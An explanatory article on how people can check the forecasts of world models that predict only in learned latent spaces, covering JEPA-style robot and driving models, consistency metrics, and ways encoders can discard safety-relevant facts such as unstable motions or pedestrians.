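# Overseeing predictors that forecast only in a learned latent space

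## What does it mean to forecast only in a latent space?

A world model is a neural network, or a pair of them, that predicts how an environment will change, usually in response to an action. Robots and experimental driving systems use world models to try out actions before taking them. Many world models predict the future as video, which a person can watch. Others predict it as a list of numbers, in a format learned during training rather than designed by people, and never turn the list into a picture, a sensor reading or a sentence. Such a list is called a *latent*, and a prediction in this form is a *latent forecast*.

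Overseeing a world model means checking its forecasts, preferably before a machine acts on them. If the forecast is a video of a robot arm knocking over a cup, an operator can see the cup fall and press stop. If the forecast is a latent, the operator needs an instrument to read it, and the instrument may be wrong too. A check can therefore fail because the latent never contained the relevant fact, because the model computed the wrong latent, or because the instrument misread a correct one. These failures look alike from outside but need different fixes.

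The best-known models of this kind use the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which Yann LeCun proposed in 2022 while he was chief AI scientist at Meta. A JEPA learns by predicting latents instead of pixels. An early version, I-JEPA, predicted the latents of hidden regions in a still image from the visible ones (*VJEPA*, 2026). V-JEPA did the same with hidden stretches of video. LeCun has since left Meta for a start-up, AMI, which is building world models with a reported $1 billion of seed money (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

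### An encoder and a predictor

*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) describes about the simplest complete model of this kind. Its *encoder* turns a camera frame of 224 by 224 pixels (150,528 colour values) into a latent of 192 numbers. Its *predictor* takes the latents of the last few frames, together with an action, and estimates the 192 numbers the encoder will produce from the next frame. The two networks have about 15 million parameters in total and train on a single graphics card in a few hours.

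The training data are recordings of frames and actions, without labels or rewards. At each moment $t$ the encoder turns the current frame into $z_t$ and the next frame into $z_{t+1}$. The predictor computes a forecast $\hat z_{t+1}$ from $z_t$ and the action $a_t$. Training then adjusts both networks to make this quantity small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1}\|^2 + \lambda \, \mathrm{SIGReg}(Z)$$

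The prediction error is the squared distance between the predicted and target latents, which is the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding numbers. If training minimizes only this error, it can reach zero by making the encoder output the same 192 numbers for every frame, because the encoder produces the target as well as the input. The predictor then forecasts those numbers correctly every time, but the latent carries no information about the world. This failure is called *collapse*. A model that predicts pixels can't reduce its error this way, because the camera determines its targets.

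SIGReg, the anti-collapse term, closes the shortcut by penalizing latents that vary too little. It projects the latents of a whole batch of frames, $Z$, onto 1,024 random directions and measures how far the values along each direction depart from a standard bell curve. This approach is based on the Cramér–Wold theorem, by which two distributions are identical if their projections match in every direction. Identical latents produce a spike instead of a bell curve, so the penalty for them is large. The weight $\lambda$, normally 0.1, scales the penalty.

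The term makes latents differ from one another but does not specify in what respects, so an encoder can satisfy it while discarding a fact that somebody will later need. The term can also be a poor fit for the environment. In Two-Room, the simplest test environment, where a dot moves through a door, LeWorldModel planned worse than the models it was compared with. Maes and colleagues suspect that a 192-dimensional bell curve is poorly suited to a world where so little varies.

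Other teams prevent collapse differently. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) freezes an existing image encoder, so training changes only the predictor and the targets stay fixed. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) computes the targets with a second copy of the encoder, whose weights are a running average of the original's. This second method works in practice, but in general it does not minimise any well-defined objective, and theorists only partly understand why it works.

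### Planning toward a goal image

A *planner*, a search procedure wrapped around the model, can use latents to choose actions even though nobody can read them. The user supplies a picture of the desired result, and the encoder turns that picture and the current camera frame into latents. The planner then proposes sequences of actions. For each sequence, the predictor forecasts the latent after the first action, uses that forecast as input for the second, and so on to the end. This chain of forecasts is called a *rollout*. The planner picks the sequence whose final latent $\hat z_H$ is closest to the goal latent $z_g$, as measured by $\|\hat z_H - z_g\|^2$.

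Suppose each latent had two numbers instead of 192. A robot arm faces a cup. The encoder maps the current frame to (1, 1) and a photograph of the cup in its intended place to (4, 2). The planner has three candidate actions, each one step long.

| Candidate action | Latent forecast | Squared distance to the goal (4, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Push left | (2, 1) | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| Push forward | (3, 3) | 1 + 1 = 2 |
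| Push right | (4, 0) | 0 + 4 = 4 |

The planner picks the forward push. The arm moves, the camera takes a new frame, and the encoder turns it into, say, (3, 2). The forecast was (3, 3), so the squared error is 1. Training reduces this same quantity, but here it can be computed only after the push. The ranking also depends on how distance is measured. Some models add up absolute differences without squaring them, and by that measure the forward push and the right push tie at 2. With a collapsed encoder, every latent would be (0, 0) and every distance would be 0, so the planner could not rank the pushes.

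Nobody can tell by looking at the pair (3, 3) whether the cup will stay upright. The encoder may give upright and toppled cups the same pair, in which case no instrument can recover the difference. It may instead give them different pairs, and the push will lead to a toppled cup at (3, 0), which the predictor failed to forecast. Or the forecast may correctly describe a toppled cup, but the operator's instrument, built on other cups, reads it as upright.

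Real planners compare far more than three pushes. LeWorldModel uses the cross-entropy method, which samples 300 random action sequences, keeps the 30 best, samples 300 more near those, and continues for up to 30 rounds. One plan can therefore require 9,000 rollouts, more than a person could review even if each were a video. Errors also accumulate along a rollout because each forecast is based on the previous one. Planners therefore forecast only a short way ahead (five predictor steps in LeWorldModel). The machine then acts, takes a new frame and plans again.

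### What training forces the latent to keep

The information a latent holds depends largely on what training penalises the network for losing. DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning system that trains inside its own world model, keeps a relatively large amount. Its latent has to support reconstructing the camera image as well as predicting the reward, so the model comes with an image decoder. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 200 works, credits DreamerV3 with stable training in more than 150 environments without manual tuning.

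MuZero, DeepMind's program for board games and Atari, trains its latent to predict reward, value (the total reward still to come) and the next move, but not to reconstruct the image. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, kept the reward and value predictions and added a latent prediction error like LeWorldModel's, again without a decoder. They argued that predicting raw observations far ahead is hard and does not necessarily lead to good control, and a single recipe worked across 104 simulated control tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, still counts TD-MPC2 among the strongest agents of its type but lists reliability in deployment as an open problem.

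A latent representation shaped by reward may omit the colour of a wall, or a bystander at the edge of the frame, if neither affects the reward. An overseer can still read one output, the predicted reward, and later compare it with the actual reward.

DINO-WM has no reward. Its latents are features from DINOv2, an image network already trained on about 124 million pictures, so they contain whatever image information DINOv2 preserves, whether or not it is relevant to the robot's task. Zhou and colleagues trained a decoder separately, only for visualisation. Performance got worse when they also used the decoder's error to train the predictor.

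The remaining models are trained only to predict latents. LeWorldModel learns its encoder and predictor together. V-JEPA 2-AC, the robot-planning version of V-JEPA 2, trains its predictor on top of a frozen encoder, which had itself learned by predicting the latents of hidden parts of videos. Neither model's training ties the latent to a picture or a score, so people have to add any legible output afterwards.

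Legible output is also scarce among other kinds of world models. Wang and colleagues surveyed 163 world-model implementations, most of which generate video or three-dimensional scenes, and found only 6 that let a user query the state of objects or physical parameters while the model runs. With video, though, a person can at least look at the output.

### The case for leaving pixels out

A video generator devotes computation to details that are unpredictable and unnecessary for planning. Assran and colleagues give the example of grass and leaves. A pixel model has to place every blade of grass in a field, while a latent model can ignore the blades and follow the object moving through them.

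They applied the idea in V-JEPA 2-AC. They first trained the encoder on more than a million hours of internet video and a million images. They then froze it and trained a predictor of about 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of footage of a Franka robot arm from the public Droid dataset. Each four-second clip came with the gripper's position in every frame, but no label for the task or for whether the attempt had succeeded.

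The latent for one frame is a 16-by-16 grid with 1,408 numbers at each point. That makes 360,448 numbers, more than the 196,608 colour values in the frame it replaces. People cannot read the latent because its numbers have no labels.

The researchers ran V-JEPA 2-AC on Franka arms in two labs, neither of which appears in the Droid dataset. They compared it with Octo, a model that imitates demonstrations, and, in one of the labs, with Cosmos, a video generator from Nvidia. Both of those models had extra training on Droid. They measured success rates over ten trials per task in each lab.

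| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC, both labs | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2-AC, lab 2 | Cosmos, lab 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% | 60% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% | 60% | – |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% | 70% | – |
| Pick and place a cup | 80% | 15% | 80% | 0% |
| Pick and place a box | 65% | 10% | 50% | 0% |

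People did part of the planning behind the pick-and-place figures. The team gave the model three goal pictures for that task (object gripped, object near its destination, object set down), and the model switched between them on a fixed schedule. The team also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked, because the model has to infer the direction of the arm's axes from the image, and the robot's base is often out of view.

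The difference is largest in planning time. On the same graphics card, Cosmos took about 4 minutes to choose one action, while V-JEPA 2-AC took about 16 seconds and evaluated ten times as many candidates. Cosmos therefore needed roughly 0.3 seconds per candidate, and V-JEPA 2-AC roughly 2 milliseconds. At 4 minutes per action, one pick-and-place run with Cosmos takes over an hour.

This is strong evidence that latent planning is practical, but weaker evidence that pixels cause the delay. The Cosmos model has 7 billion parameters and builds each forecast by repeated denoising, and the planner scored both models by distances in their own latent spaces. Much of the difference in speed may come from comparing a small network that runs once with a large one that runs many times.

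Smaller latents speed up planning further. LeWorldModel represents a frame with about 200 times fewer vectors than DINO-WM and completes a plan in under a second, up to 48 times faster. It also did better than DINO-WM at Push-T, a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block into position, but slightly worse at moving a cube in three dimensions. An overseer who wants to decode or inspect every candidate has to do so within the same second.

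### Robots and cars in 2026

By late 2026, latent planning had advanced well beyond the original tabletop demonstration. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained predictors of up to 8 billion parameters on recordings from 12 kinds of robot, again using a frozen V-JEPA encoder. In tests on a real Franka arm, they supplied one picture of the final state and no intermediate goals. The largest model succeeded in 67% of grasps, 50% of lifts and 27% of pick-and-place attempts. Planning took several seconds even when split across many graphics cards, which is usable but not real time.

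A planner has less time to choose a trajectory when driving. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compressed the latents of a frozen image encoder and cut the time for comparing 256 candidate trajectories to 0.8 seconds per scene, against 92 seconds for DINO-WM and 101 for a similar model. Across 12,146 recorded scenes, with goals about 20 metres away, the chosen trajectory ended an average of 4.0 metres from the true position. LeWorldModel, retrained for the same task, was slightly faster, but its error was 14.6 metres, so a latent can be too small. The test gave the planner the real future camera frame as its goal, which would not be available to a car on the road.

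*ActWorld-JEPA* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does not use a goal picture. An ordinary driving planner proposes and scores 32 trajectories, the predictor forecasts a latent future for each, and a small network uses that future to make a limited correction to the score. Training rewards the system for choosing the candidate closest to what an expert driver did. It scored 94.1 out of 100 on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded traffic that does not react to the car. The score is somewhat inflated because the team calibrated the final selection step with feedback from the test set. Still, the latent forecast helps choose the car's trajectory, which is the system's only output.

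### Units for an unreadable quantity

In the cup example, the forecast missed by a squared distance of 1. This distance has no physical unit, and doubling every number in the latent space would turn it into 4. Researchers who test latent forecasts and the alarms built on them therefore rely on measures that don't need a physical unit.

**R²** compares a model's squared errors with those of a baseline that always guesses the average outcome: $R^2 = 1 - \sum (y - \hat y)^2 / \sum (y - \bar y)^2$, where $y$ is the outcome, $\hat y$ the prediction and $\bar y$ the average outcome. A perfect model scores 1, one that only matches the baseline scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

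**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that an alarm gives a randomly chosen failure a higher score than a randomly chosen success. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1, but AUROC doesn't specify what score should trigger the alarm.

**Conformal calibration** is a way to set such a threshold from the model's errors on held-out cases with known outcomes. The threshold is the value that, say, 90% of those errors stay below, so the error on a new case will also stay below it with a probability of about 90%. This guarantee holds on average, not for each case, and it no longer applies when the new cases differ in kind from the held-out ones.

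## What would make a latent forecast correct, and can that be measured?

The simplest test of a latent forecast, as in the cup example, is to wait for the outcome, encode the new camera frame and measure how far it is from the forecast. Anyone who keeps a robot's frames and actions can repeat this for every forecast the robot makes. Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues (2026) note in *world2vec* that the forecast and the encoded outcome both come from observations and actions alone, so the test requires no labels or knowledge of the true state of the world.

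A latent forecast is scored against the encoder's latent for the actual outcome, so its error measures only how closely the predictor matches the encoder. If the encoder gives upright and toppled cups the same latent, a forecast can have zero error whether or not the cup falls.

### Checking before the outcome exists

The comparison also comes too late to stop the push. *MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) points out that a wrong latent forecast can look statistically ordinary, so the error shows up only when the true future arrives. By then, a planner may have acted on the forecast.

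Checking a forecast before acting on it requires a substitute for the outcome, which isn't known yet. Alrasheed and colleagues trained a network on real transitions to estimate how far a forecast lies from the latents that could come next. On two simulated navigation tasks, the network detected wrong forecasts with an AUROC of up to 0.80.

*Pixels to Proofs* (2026) describes a different substitute, the model's own track record. Conformal calibration on past transitions puts an error bound around each new forecast, and the planner must stay in the region of latent space those transitions cover. The bound is a distance between latents, so it doesn't account for information the encoder dropped.

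Both methods depend on comparing forecasts with what later happened. One uses past errors to set its bound, and computing the detector's AUROC required knowing the real futures. The way we measure correctness after an event therefore also matters for checks made before it.

### Two conditions for a faithful model

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, give a definition of a correct model. Let $s_t$ be the true state of the environment, such as the position and speed of every moving part. An action $a_t$ changes it to $s_{t+1}$. The encoder computes a latent $z_t$ from the observations and actions so far, and the predictor $\hat f$ computes the next latent. The model is *faithful* if it meets two conditions:

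1. **Dynamics equivariance:** $\hat f(z_t, a_t) = z_{t+1}$. Predicting from the current latent gives the same result as letting the action happen and encoding what follows.
2. **State sufficiency:** if $z_t = z'_{t'}$, then $s_t = s'_{t'}$. Two moments share a latent only if they share a state.

The conditions have to hold only after some initial number of observations, since a single frame can't show how fast anything is moving.

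A collapsed model meets the equivariance condition perfectly but fails state sufficiency completely. A model with a perfect encoder and a bad predictor meets state sufficiency but fails equivariance. Recorded frames are enough to test equivariance, but testing state sufficiency requires the true state, which in practice only a simulator provides.

State sufficiency is also very demanding. The latent has to preserve the whole state, so a model that ignores blades of grass isn't faithful, even though ignoring such details was the argument for leaving pixels out. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider want the requirement this strict because a model that keeps everything can serve any task. This works for a pendulum, whose state is three numbers, but nobody can write down the state of a street, so an overseer would have to settle for a list of facts the latent must keep.

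### Latent rollout consistency

To measure equivariance, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider start a rollout at the beginning of each recorded episode and feed the predictor the actions that were really taken. After $H$ steps they compare the forecast $\hat z_{e,H}$ for episode $e$ with the latent $z_{e,H}$ encoded from what happened. *Latent rollout consistency* (LRC) is the R² of this comparison:

$$\mathrm{LRC}(H) = 1 - \frac{\sum_e \| z_{e,H} - \hat z_{e,H} \|^2}{\sum_e \| z_{e,H} - \bar z_H \|^2}$$

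Here $\bar z_H$ is the average encoded latent at step $H$. A faithful model scores 100% at every horizon $H$.

A partially collapsed model can still score well. Suppose an encoder keeps only the colour of the tablecloth, which differs between episodes but never changes within one. A predictor that copies the last latent forward then makes no errors, and LRC is 100% at every horizon, although the latent contains no information about the cup. If the encoder collapses completely and gives every frame exactly the same latent, both sums are zero and the score is undefined.

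This partly happens in real models. Schmidt and colleagues, from the same research group, trained small models on rollouts of up to 40 steps to raise LRC. One version reached an LRC of 89% one second ahead on CartPole, a simulated task in which a moving cart must swing up a hinged pole and balance it. Yet a network trained to recover the true state from the model's latents reached an R² of only 39%. The forecasts closely matched the encoder's latents, but the encoder had either lost much of the state or stored it in a form the network couldn't use.

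Low raw prediction error is an even easier test to pass. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that when LeWorldModel was trained without its anti-collapse term, its latent error fell by more than four orders of magnitude, while planning success dropped from 92% to 2% on the block-pushing task Push-T and also fell on three other tasks. The evaluation sizes varied, and the team treats the comparison as an illustration. Subramanian (2026), in *Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry*, found a milder case in which training on squared error alone cut ten-step latent error by a factor of 8.36, but the latents varied along only a few directions.

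Slow scenes inflate scores as well. In *Persistence Floors*, Surazhsky, Elovici and Brafman (2026) report a navigation model that explained 97.94% of the variance in the next latent, while copying the previous latent explained 99.62%. They recommend reporting the score from copying next to the model's. The learned target also needs its own audit because, they warn, an encoder can defeat this comparison by including a signal that changes fast and is trivial to predict, such as a copy of the action.

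Schmidt and colleagues added a retrieval test for this reason, in which the forecast has to be closer to the latent of the real outcome than to the latents of 512 decoys. Near-identical latents fail this test, and the CartPole model above picked the right outcome only 37% of the time. The test still can't show that the latents differ in the ways an overseer cares about.

### Breaking one part at a time

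Before studying trained models, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider deliberately introduced failures. They planned in CartPole with the true simulator instead of a learned model, so that they could corrupt one part and know which one was faulty. Along with reward and LRC, they tracked *probes*, small models trained on labelled examples to predict a fact from a latent.

One version used the true state as the latent and added noise to the transitions. The probes' R² stayed at 1 at every noise level, while reward and LRC fell. These probes read latents encoded from the present, so they test what the encoder kept, not what the model forecasts. An overseer who relied on them would know exactly where the pole is but would get no warning that the model is wrong about where it will go.

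A second version scrambled the state through an invertible network, which loses no information, and again added noise to the transitions. A linear probe now recovered the state poorly even without noise, while a nonlinear probe recovered it perfectly throughout. Reward again tracked LRC.

The remaining version kept the transitions exact and put the noise in the encoder. Probes still did well, and reward could stay high, but LRC collapsed because a small error in the starting latent grows along a rollout. So a low LRC can result from encoder error even when the predictor's transitions are exact.

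Min and colleagues have a way to separate the predictor's errors from problems with the encoder or the distance score. They reset a simulator to one starting state, ran 300 different action sequences from it, and ranked the results by their distance from the goal latent. They did this once with the forecasts and once with latents encoded from the real outcomes, then compared each ranking with the physical results. For LeWorldModel on Reacher, where a two-jointed arm has to touch a target, the rank correlation with the physical results was 0.46 using forecasts and 0.98 using encoded outcomes, so the predictor lost an ordering that the encoder had kept. On a cube-moving task both correlations were near zero, so a perfect predictor would not have helped. The problem there was either the encoder or the use of latent distance as a score.

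The method depends on being able to rewind the world. A real robot gets one outcome, for the one action it took.

### Seventy-two models on three simple tasks

In their main experiment, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel on each of three tasks, CartPole, Reacher and Pendulum (in which a motor has to swing a pole upright). They trained each model on camera images and, separately, on the simulator's true state, which includes velocities. Four training runs (seeds) for every combination produced 72 models.

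For each task, they measured LRC on 1,000 recorded episodes of random actions. They measured reward in separate episodes in which each model controlled the task; the maximum reward was about 1,000. LeWorldModel has no controller of its own, so they gave it a planner that scored rollouts by reading the physical state from the forecasts.

Some of the CartPole results show how far reward and LRC can diverge. In the last two rows, the model received a single camera frame plus the true velocities. The velocity error is a probe's error as a percentage of the error of a control probe trained on shuffled labels.

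| Model | Input | LRC, 10 steps | LRC, 30 steps | Reward | Velocity error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | True state | 95.2% | 81.9% | 871 | 2.3% |
| TD-MPC2 | True state | 97.4% | 83.4% | 878 | 1.2% |
| LeWorldModel | True state | 100.0% | 99.9% | 757 | 0.7% |
| TD-MPC2 | Frame and velocities | 79.5% | 5.0% | 865 | 1.8% |
| LeWorldModel | Frame and velocities | 99.3% | 94.4% | 195 | 1.3% |

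TD-MPC2 balanced the pole about equally well whether its 30-step forecasts were good or almost worthless. LeWorldModel's 30-step forecasts were accurate, but it failed the task, probably because swinging the pole up takes more than 30 steps.

With ordinary camera input, TD-MPC2's ten-step LRC on CartPole fell to 29.6% and DreamerV3's to 63.8%. Averaged over the three tasks, both still earned high rewards despite low 30-step LRC. For models working from pixels, the results support the claim in the paper's abstract that none of the models solves a task by modelling it faithfully. As a claim about all the models, it is a little too strong, since LeWorldModel with true states solved CartPole with an LRC of 99.9%.

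Random actions take a model to states it seldom visits when it is in control, which could make its forecasts look worse than they are. So Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider repeated the analysis on episodes where each model was in control. LRC was the same or lower, except for LeWorldModel on Reacher from pixels, where it levelled off near 70% instead of collapsing.

The other objection is that each model's score comes from its own latent space. As a cross-check, probes converted the forecasts into physical quantities, which were compared with the true states. The latent and physical scores had a rank correlation of 0.81. Most pixel-based models looked somewhat better by the physical measure, but high reward still coincided with inaccurate rollouts. The probes were trained on encoded latents, so they may be inaccurate on forecasts that drift away from those latents.

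### Where the error comes from

Positions were easy to read from the encoded latents, with probe errors of 0–7% of the control's in most conditions. For velocities, the errors were 3–22% of the control's, and clearly worse in models trained from pixels. A predictor that starts with the wrong velocity will soon predict the wrong position as well.

On CartPole, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested this by removing and restoring velocity information. When TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel received one frame instead of three, the velocity error rose to about 130%, worse than the control. Supplying the true velocities cut the error to 1–2% and improved both models' rollouts considerably, though not to the level of models that received the true state. DreamerV3 didn't benefit.

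A model can also fail when its input contains every fact it needs, because it may not learn to use them. LeWorldModel received the full CartPole state after an invertible scrambling, which loses no information. It solved the task with one layer of scrambling but failed with two or three.

### Good control from bad forecasts

If the forecasts are poor, something else must account for the controller's performance. TD-MPC2's normal controller plans only three steps ahead. A value network scores everything after that, and a policy network suggests actions. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed both networks and the reward predictor, froze the encoder and predictor, and planned with rollouts alone. A probe read the physical state from each forecast, and the planner chose the actions that brought that state closest to the goal. They ran three seeds per condition.

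Models trained on true states still reached a reward of about 900 on Pendulum and CartPole, as high as with the normal controller, once the planner looked at least 20 to 50 steps ahead. Models trained on pixels reached only about 550 on Pendulum and 400 on CartPole. On Reacher, where looking one step ahead is enough, both reached about 950. The extra networks had evidently been compensating for inaccurate rollouts, although probe errors may explain some of the lost reward.

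TD-MPC2's controller plans only three steps ahead, so a 30-step rollout tests forecasts that the controller never uses. It can still behave sensibly even if the model gets a low LRC score on that rollout. But an overseer who ran the model 30 steps ahead to see what the machine was about to do would be misled.

*Recovered or Memorized?* (Francisco, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar limit in a small separate study of TD-MPC2 on a pendulum. In six of seven training set-ups, the model's ten-step rollouts clearly beat baselines that replayed memorised transitions. At 25 steps, no set-up clearly beat a baseline that assumed nothing moves. When the team made small changes to the latent state, the model's response at ten steps or more was further from the simulator's than if the model had not responded at all.

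Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider then tested whether reward and LRC were related across more tasks, using a released TD-MPC2 model with 317 million parameters, trained from states on 30 simulated control tasks. They measured 30-step LRC on each task and found that its rank correlation with reward was indistinguishable from zero (−0.11, p = 0.56). On most of the tasks with a walking robot, the model earned nearly the maximum reward with an LRC close to zero. Thirty tasks are too few to exclude a modest relation, but reward was no guide to which rollouts to trust. LRC did fall as the number of state variables rose (ρ = −0.53), so it may be a problem for systems more complicated than a walking robot.

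Forecast error can be a poor guide to planning success even in LeWorldModel, whose planner relies only on the forecasts. Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, continued training the model on Push-T and tested it after each pass through the data. The first pass reduced one-step error by 32% and raised planning success from 90% to 94%. Over the 15 checkpoints from that point on, error fell by a further 11% on average but had almost no correlation with success (r = −0.010). Their test couldn't detect differences smaller than about 4 to 7 percentage points. Still, a planner only needs to rank actions correctly, and quite different levels of error can produce the same ranking.

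Success at a task doesn't verify the forecasts behind it. A robot with a long record of successful grasps may have a good model, or it may have a good value network and a model whose forecasts become inaccurate after a few steps. The difference matters when someone uses the rollouts for another purpose, such as predicting whether the arm will hit a bystander.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present their results as counterexamples and don't suggest that every latent world model fails this way. They studied three model families on simple, deterministic tasks and leave open what happens in environments that are random, partly hidden or much larger. Schmidt and colleagues found that noise in the environment limits how high LRC can go, because even the best possible forecast can't match an outcome that chance decides. A low LRC on a busy road could therefore come from a bad predictor or from unpredictable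 traffic.

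## What can the encoder leave out before any check begins?

Comparing forecasts with encoded outcomes can't reveal a fact that the encoder left out. Suppose a robot is about to tip an opaque cup. An ordinary camera can't show whether the liquid inside is scalding, so an encoder can't record that from its pictures. The camera may show a phone next to the cup, but the encoder may produce the same latent with or without the phone. Or the latent may reflect a spill once liquid reaches the table, but not whether the cup was full or empty beforehand. A thermal camera would reveal the heat, and different training might make the encoder record the phone. To avoid the spill, the robot has to sense the cup's weight or act more cautiously.

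The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) calls it *state aliasing* when different situations end up with the same internal state. It adds that this can also happen when a model fails to combine earlier observations with the current one. Instead of state sufficiency, the survey requires only that the latent preserve the distinctions that affect whether an action is dangerous. Training a model to predict latents doesn't guarantee that they preserve even these distinctions.

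### A growing coordinate outside the latent

A balancing pole or a walking robot has *unstable directions*, combinations of position and speed along which a small deviation keeps growing unless a controller corrects it. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) proves that an encoder can minimize the usual training objective (prediction error plus SIGReg) while discarding every unstable direction.

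A system with two coordinates is enough to show how. One coordinate, $x$, grows by a factor of 1.2 at each step, and the other, $y$, shrinks by a factor of 0.8. The action $a_t$ pushes both:

$$x_{t+1} = 1.2\,x_t + a_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = 0.8\,y_t + 0.6\,a_t$$

The encoder keeps only $y$, so $z_t = y_t$. The predictor computes $0.8\,z_t + 0.6\,a_t$, which equals the next latent exactly for every action. If both coordinates start at 1 and nobody pushes, the result is as follows.

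| Step | Unseen coordinate $x$ | Encoded latent $y$ | Latent forecast | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | – | – |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 20 | 38.3 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |

After 20 steps the unseen coordinate is about 38 times larger, but in the latent the system appears to have settled down. Latent rollout consistency is 100%. SIGReg doesn't help either, because if $y$ follows a bell curve across the training data, the encoder can minimize the penalty just by rescaling $y$.

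No controller that reads only this latent can stabilise the system. Suppose two starting states have the same $y$ but different values of $x$. The controller receives the same latents in both cases, so it applies the same actions. These actions shift both values of $x$ equally, so the difference between them still grows by a factor of 1.2 per step, and at least one of them must grow without bound. Toso and colleagues proved more generally that a controller can stabilise a linear system from the latent if and only if every direction that doesn't decay on its own affects the latent.

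Under the theorem, training *can* end this way but need not. An encoder that keeps $x$ may reach the same minimum, but the objective does not favor it. The training data can then influence which encoder is learned. In its two-coordinate example, with factors of 1.25 and 0.85, the team made the starting deviations 30 times smaller along the growing direction, because a robot that avoids falling rarely records a large lean. A one-number latent trained on these data learned a direction far from the unstable one, and the controller built on it failed.

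An encoder can discard unstable directions even when it is trained on long rollouts. Lutkus, Lindemann and Tu (2026), in *Learning Stabilizing Latent Feedback Controllers via Multi-Step Backward Losses*, proved independently that for any rollout length, some encoders minimise the latent prediction error while discarding these directions. They also simulated a flexible arm of 20 sections that can lose its balance through one bending motion. A model they trained on 40-step latent prediction with SIGReg predicted that every disturbance near the upright position would die away. Under a controller designed from that model, the simulated arm hit the ground within 0.46 seconds.

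### Rebuilding the actions

Toso and colleagues propose adding another network during training to reconstruct the actions taken in a short window from the window's first and last latents. If the encoder drops a direction that only the actions could have changed, different action sequences lead to the same pair of latents, and the network can't recover which sequence was taken. The reconstruction error then pushes the encoder to keep that direction.

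The guarantee applies to linear systems with linear networks. If the network reconstructs every action exactly and the training actions are varied enough, the encoder has kept every direction that actions can reach within the window. Exact reconstruction requires that the number of action values in the window exceed neither the latent dimension nor the state dimension.

That last condition matters in the two-coordinate example. A one-number latent allows exact reconstruction over only one step, and the faulty encoder passes there because anyone can recover the action from consecutive latents as $(z_{t+1} - 0.8\,z_t)/0.6$ without knowing $x$. With a two-number latent and a two-step window, exact reconstruction forces the encoder to keep both coordinates.

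When the latent is too small for exact reconstruction, the extra term can still help. The effect of an early push grows in $x$ and fades in $y$, so over a long window $x$ carries more information about the actions. With this term, even the one-number latent in the team's example captured the unstable direction, and its controller worked.

On CartPole with camera images, a linear feedback rule computed from the model balanced the pole in none of ten trials after ordinary training and in all ten with action reconstruction. In a simulated walking task, the average distance covered rose from 0.06 metres to 9.15. Planning with the true simulator gave 14.43 metres.

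The CartPole result is weaker evidence of lost information than it appears. A sampling planner using the ordinary model also succeeded in all ten trials, so the latent must have held enough information to balance the pole. The linear rule needs an accurate model of small movements around the balance point, which ordinary training may not have provided. The encoder also received the true position and speed along with the images. When the team removed those measurements from models built on one frozen image encoder, success fell to zero with every controller.

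Action reconstruction can't restore what a frozen encoder has already discarded. With a frozen DINOv2 encoder, the type used in DINO-WM, no version of the training produced a working linear controller. However, DINOv2 also turned tiny movements of the pole into jumps about 25 times as large in the latent space, so the cause may be something other than missing information.

Lutkus and colleagues instead recommend a decoder that must reconstruct the full state at every step of a long latent rollout. They proved that for linear systems this yields a latent from which a suitable controller can stabilise the real system, provided the latent has enough dimensions to represent every direction in which the state doesn't decay. Reconstructing only one step ahead isn't enough. Their method kept the flexible arm upright, but it requires recordings of the full state, which a robot with only a camera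 doesn't have.

### Facts that actions don't change

An encoder trained with action reconstruction may discard information that an overseer needs. A pedestrian crossing the road matters to a car, but the car's steering doesn't move the pedestrian, so action reconstruction does little to make the encoder represent the pedestrian. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026), which uses one-step action reconstruction to prevent collapse, describes it as an advantage that the encoder keeps information relevant to the actions "while discarding the rest".

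*Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (Pendharkar, 2026) isolated this problem in tiny artificial images. One corner patch switched randomly between light and dark, and its state determined which action would earn the reward. The agent couldn't influence the patch. A probe recovered the patch's state 51% of the time from the latents of an ordinary JEPA and 52% of the time from those of a model with action reconstruction. Guessing gives 50%. The latents varied richly in other respects, so they hadn't collapsed. Enlarging the latent from 16 numbers to 1,024 raised the probe's accuracy on the JEPA only to 56%.

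Training the latent to predict the reward raised the probe's accuracy to 100%, and labelling 2% of the transitions with rewards gave 77%. A model trained to reconstruct the image also kept the patch, along with every irrelevant detail. Pendharkar deliberately chose the hardest case, a feature set by a coin flip at every step. When the patch became more predictable, the JEPA began to keep it. A pedestrian is much more predictable than a coin flip, so the experiment shows that the failure can happen, but not how often it happens on a road.

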